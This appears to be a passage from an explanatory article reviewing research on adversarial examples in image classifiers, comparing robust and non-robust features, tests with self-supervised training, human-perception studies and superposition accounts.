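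Their task with two Gaussian clouds is a simple example of the problem. The faithful explanation of a linear classifier is its list of weights, and a person would expect the weights to point from one class centre towards the other. In the earlier example, the centres differ mainly in the wide coordinate, yet the standard classifier's weights were 1 for the wide coordinate and 125 for the narrow one. They pointed about 87 degrees away from the line between the centres. After robust training, the weights were 0.98 and 4.1, and the angle was about 74 degrees. Ilyas and colleagues prove that robust training can reduce the largest possible angle of this kind.

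The argument depends on the premise that people can't understand fragile features, which doesn't follow from the definitions. A non-robust feature is one that a small change can reverse, and a person may still be able to understand it. Nakkiran's example of a faint blue tint that suggests "airplane" is fragile but easy to explain. The experiments support the more modest conclusion that an explanation showing only what people can see in the picture will leave out part of what a standard model uses.

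### Do other ways of training find the same patterns?

All the evidence so far comes from supervised learning, in which the network trains on labelled images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li and colleagues argue that a truly useful feature should also help networks that learn in other ways. They tested three kinds of self-supervised learning: contrastive learning, masked image modelling (filling in hidden patches) and diffusion (removing noise added to the image).

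To build their feature sets, they altered randomly chosen pictures with the method used to make the robust dataset. They used a robust classifier for the robust features and a standard classifier for the non-robust ones. For the non-robust set, they also limited the change to each picture to an ℓ2 norm of 0.5, a limit the 2019 version of the method didn't have. The resulting pictures look like the random ones they started from.

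Li and colleagues trained each network on one of these sets, froze it, trained a linear classifier on its outputs with the same set's labels, and tested the combination on ordinary images. They report the accuracy as a share of what the same method achieves with the original training images.

| Data and training method | Share kept, robust features | Share kept, non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
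| CIFAR-10, contrastive | 79.1% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10, worst of the four methods | 79.1% | 30.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, supervised | 88.0% | 64.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, contrastive | 77.5% | 7.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, diffusion | 86.1% | 14.1% |

The difference is large, and Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. They compare them to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that an attacker adds to training images so that a network associates it with a class.

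Feature sets made from self-supervised models were just as specialised. The next table gives clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 for non-robust sets that Li and colleagues built from random noise. Guessing gets 10%.

| Model used to make the set | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked images | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Masked images | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
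| Diffusion | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

Adversarial examples followed the same pattern, transferring well between three architectures trained with labels but poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when both were ResNets. The separation is partial, however. An attack on the contrastive loss lowered classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, but a simplified version, which just pushed the image's internal features away from their original values, lowered it to 33.2%. An attack on the classification loss lowered it to 0.8%.

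I would expect some of this gap even if non-robust features were perfectly real.

️

A non-robust training image looks like a randomly chosen picture, and self-supervised training doesn't use labels, so nothing directs the network towards the faint pattern instead of the visible scene. Masked modelling and diffusion train the network to restore pixel values, and the pattern changes those values by only about two steps out of 255, which hardly affects the training loss. The linear classifier added at the end can use the pattern only if the network has kept it.

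The scores are also higher than "useless" suggests. A CIFAR-10 network that keeps 30.7% of its usual accuracy beats guessing if its usual accuracy is above 33%. And contrastive networks clearly respond to perturbations made with a supervised model, because adversarial poisons seriously damaged them in tests by Wang and colleagues.

The most important difference between non-robust features and a backdoor mark is that models trained on non-robust features do well on clean test images, as Li and colleagues' own supervised results confirm. A backdoor mark is absent from those images, so learning it doesn't help a model classify them.

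Li and colleagues also questioned the 2019 work's other main claim, that ordinary training on the robust dataset gives a robust model. They used AutoAttack, a combination of several attacks that is harder to withstand than PGD alone. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, their model kept 18.9% accuracy, not far below the 21.9% that Ilyas and colleagues had measured with PGD. At an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 it kept 12.4%, but this is a harsher test because it allows perturbations with an ℓ2 size of up to 0.87. Without data augmentation, the two figures were only 8.2% and 4.3%.

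Self-supervised training on robust features gave models almost no resistance to adversarial attacks. When the training set was made from a supervised robust model, the worst of the four methods kept 0.23% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack. Li and colleagues conclude that vulnerability doesn't come from the data alone. Engstrom and colleagues had already said they never meant to claim that it did.

These results limit the 2019 claim without refuting it. Ilyas and colleagues define a useful feature by its correlation with the label, which doesn't depend on whether a diffusion model would pick the feature up. Li and colleagues also did not test the fixed-target set, which provides the best evidence for the 2019 claim. But their results give good reason to reject the view that non-robust features are as general as shapes and colours. Engstrom and colleagues had already written in 2019 that some of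 these features might be learnable only by certain architectures.

Neither side has shown where the patterns come from. They could be properties of the animals and vehicles, as fur texture is, or they could come from the way people photograph, select and compress the pictures. Either kind would predict the label on test images from a similar source, so accuracy on those images can't distinguish between them.

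### Are people really blind to the perturbations?

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether adversarial perturbations affect people who see a picture only briefly. Their 38 participants saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of high-contrast patterns, and then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The attack targeted ten networks at once, each with an added layer that imitates the blurring of the human eye. As a control, the researchers turned the perturbation upside down before adding it, which keeps its size and general look but ruins its effect on networks.

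People made more mistakes with the adversarial pictures than with the controls. Another test used pictures for which neither answer was right, such as an airplane perturbed towards "dog" in a session about cats and dogs. Participants chose the attack's target more often than chance, so the perturbation did more than make the picture harder to recognize.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, used much smaller changes and let participants compare two nearly identical versions of a photograph with no time limit. In one experiment, with 389 participants, the attack had altered the two versions towards different classes, and the photograph belonged to neither class. For example, a participant might have to say which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat. Participants chose the picture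 altered towards the class in the question more often than the other, even when the changes were the smallest tested.

Both groups used perturbations that work on many networks. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) compared perturbations crafted with standard and robust ResNet-50s, using the same nine Restricted ImageNet classes as the 2019 experiment. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of the nine classes.

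The 2019 budgets, spread evenly, change each pixel value by about two steps out of 255. The changes in the human experiments range from about that size to twenty times as large.

| Experiment | Budget | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | ℓ∞, 32 steps (40 when neither answer was right) | Error rate up by roughly 4 to 9 points over the upside-down control |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, smallest budget | ℓ∞, 2 steps | 52% of choices favour the target, against 50% by chance |
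| Gaziv and colleagues, standard crafting model | ℓ2, up to 30 (about 20 steps per value) | Almost none |
| Gaziv and colleagues, robust crafting model | ℓ2, 30 | About 90% of answers change; 60% name the target when there is one |

The figure of 4 to 9 points comes from Veerabadran and colleagues, who report an experiment with the same design and numbers of participants. At their smallest budget, a network that wasn't used to create the perturbations chose the target 85.3% of the time. So people do respond slightly to perturbations of roughly the 2019 size, but far less than a network does, and detecting their response takes hundreds of participants.

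It is also unclear whether people respond to the same patterns that the relabelled models learned from. Veerabadran and colleagues found that people preferred perturbations from networks built on self-attention, the mechanism behind vision transformers, to those from convolutional networks. The preferred perturbations followed the edges in the picture more closely, so people may be noticing faint traces of ordinary visible features, like the robust features that leak into the random-target set.

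The results of Gaziv and colleagues also support this. Under the same ℓ2 budget, people hardly react to changes found using a standard model but react strongly to changes found using a robust one. So human vision isn't stable against every small change, and an ℓ2 budget is a poor guide to what people will notice. But people do seem largely insensitive to the changes that affect standard models most, and those changes carried the labels in the 2019 experiments.

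Experiments with more conspicuous images have had mixed results. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often anticipate a network's label for pictures such as television static. Dujmović and colleagues (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that agreement with the network fell to near chance once they controlled for the choice of images and answers. People can see these patterns, so neither result is much evidence about features they can't see.

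### Could crowded representations explain it?

Superposition, in which a network's features have overlapping directions, offers a different reason why the perturbations look meaningless. If feature i has strength a_i and direction v_i, the network's reading of feature j is

$$a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,\langle v_i,v_j\rangle$$

Small amounts of interference from other features can add up. Suppose the direction for "cat" overlaps by 0.1 with the direction for each of 100 unrelated features. An attack that raises each of those features by 0.1 raises the reading for "cat" by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, without adding anything that looks like a cat. Ordinary images rarely activate so many features in the right combination.

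Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that adversarial examples may be mainly caused by superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. In small artificial networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units, more superposition generally made the network easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. They could not control superposition in a real network, so they looked for signs of it in ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet, using sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a network's internal values from a small number of features. The autoencoders worked better on robust models, which suggests that features overlap less in those models. In the last stage of the network, images altered by PGD attacks also activated about 2.8 times as many features as clean images.

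Stevinson and colleagues claim, more cautiously, that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but isn't necessary for it. They inserted a narrow layer before the class scores of vision transformers and used the overlap between class directions to predict which other classes an attack would disturb. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between prediction and measurement was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. Strong weight decay, a common training setting that keeps parameters small, produced a similar effect without the narrow layer. A standard ResNet-50 has 2,048 values in its last layer, so overlap between ten class directions is probably not the main problem there, although other features may still overlap.

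Gorton and Lewis give learning from relabelled images one line in a table. They say that attacks contain interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits, and they offer no experiment on it. The linear network that Stevinson and colleagues analyse makes it possible to check whether the idea could work. That network turns an image x into a smaller list of numbers Wx and scores class k as z_k = w_k · Wx. The best ℓ2 attack from class j to class k is proportional to

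$$W^{\top}(w_k-w_j)$$

Such an attack can add a lot of evidence for classes other than the target. For example, if five classes have directions evenly spaced around a circle, pushing an image from one class to its neighbour raises the evidence for the target class by 0.69 units, but raises the evidence for the next class along by 1.12.

Now suppose the targets are random, and a new linear classifier uses the average perturbation for each label as that label's weights. If the visible content cancels out and we ignore differences in the attacks' lengths, the new score for class k is proportional to

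$$(w_k-\bar w)\cdot Wx=z_k(x)-\bar z(x)$$

where the bars denote averages over the classes. The subtracted term is the same for every class, so the new classifier ranks the classes exactly as the old one did. With fixed targets, the subtracted term is the score of whichever class the attack pushed towards k. It then differs between classes, and the ranking can change.

Superposition is therefore compatible with learning from relabelled images, at least in this simple case. But the new classifier does well on real images only because the old classifier's scores track real evidence about the classes. Overlap explains why a small, odd-looking change can move those scores, and we still need the original account to explain why learning from that change helps on real images.

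The two accounts still disagree about what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues argue that it depends on the data and the chosen perturbation budget. In Stevinson and colleagues' account, the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which directions it overlaps. One could test this by crafting fixed-target sets with models that differ only in how crowded their representations are, then comparing what new models learn from each set.
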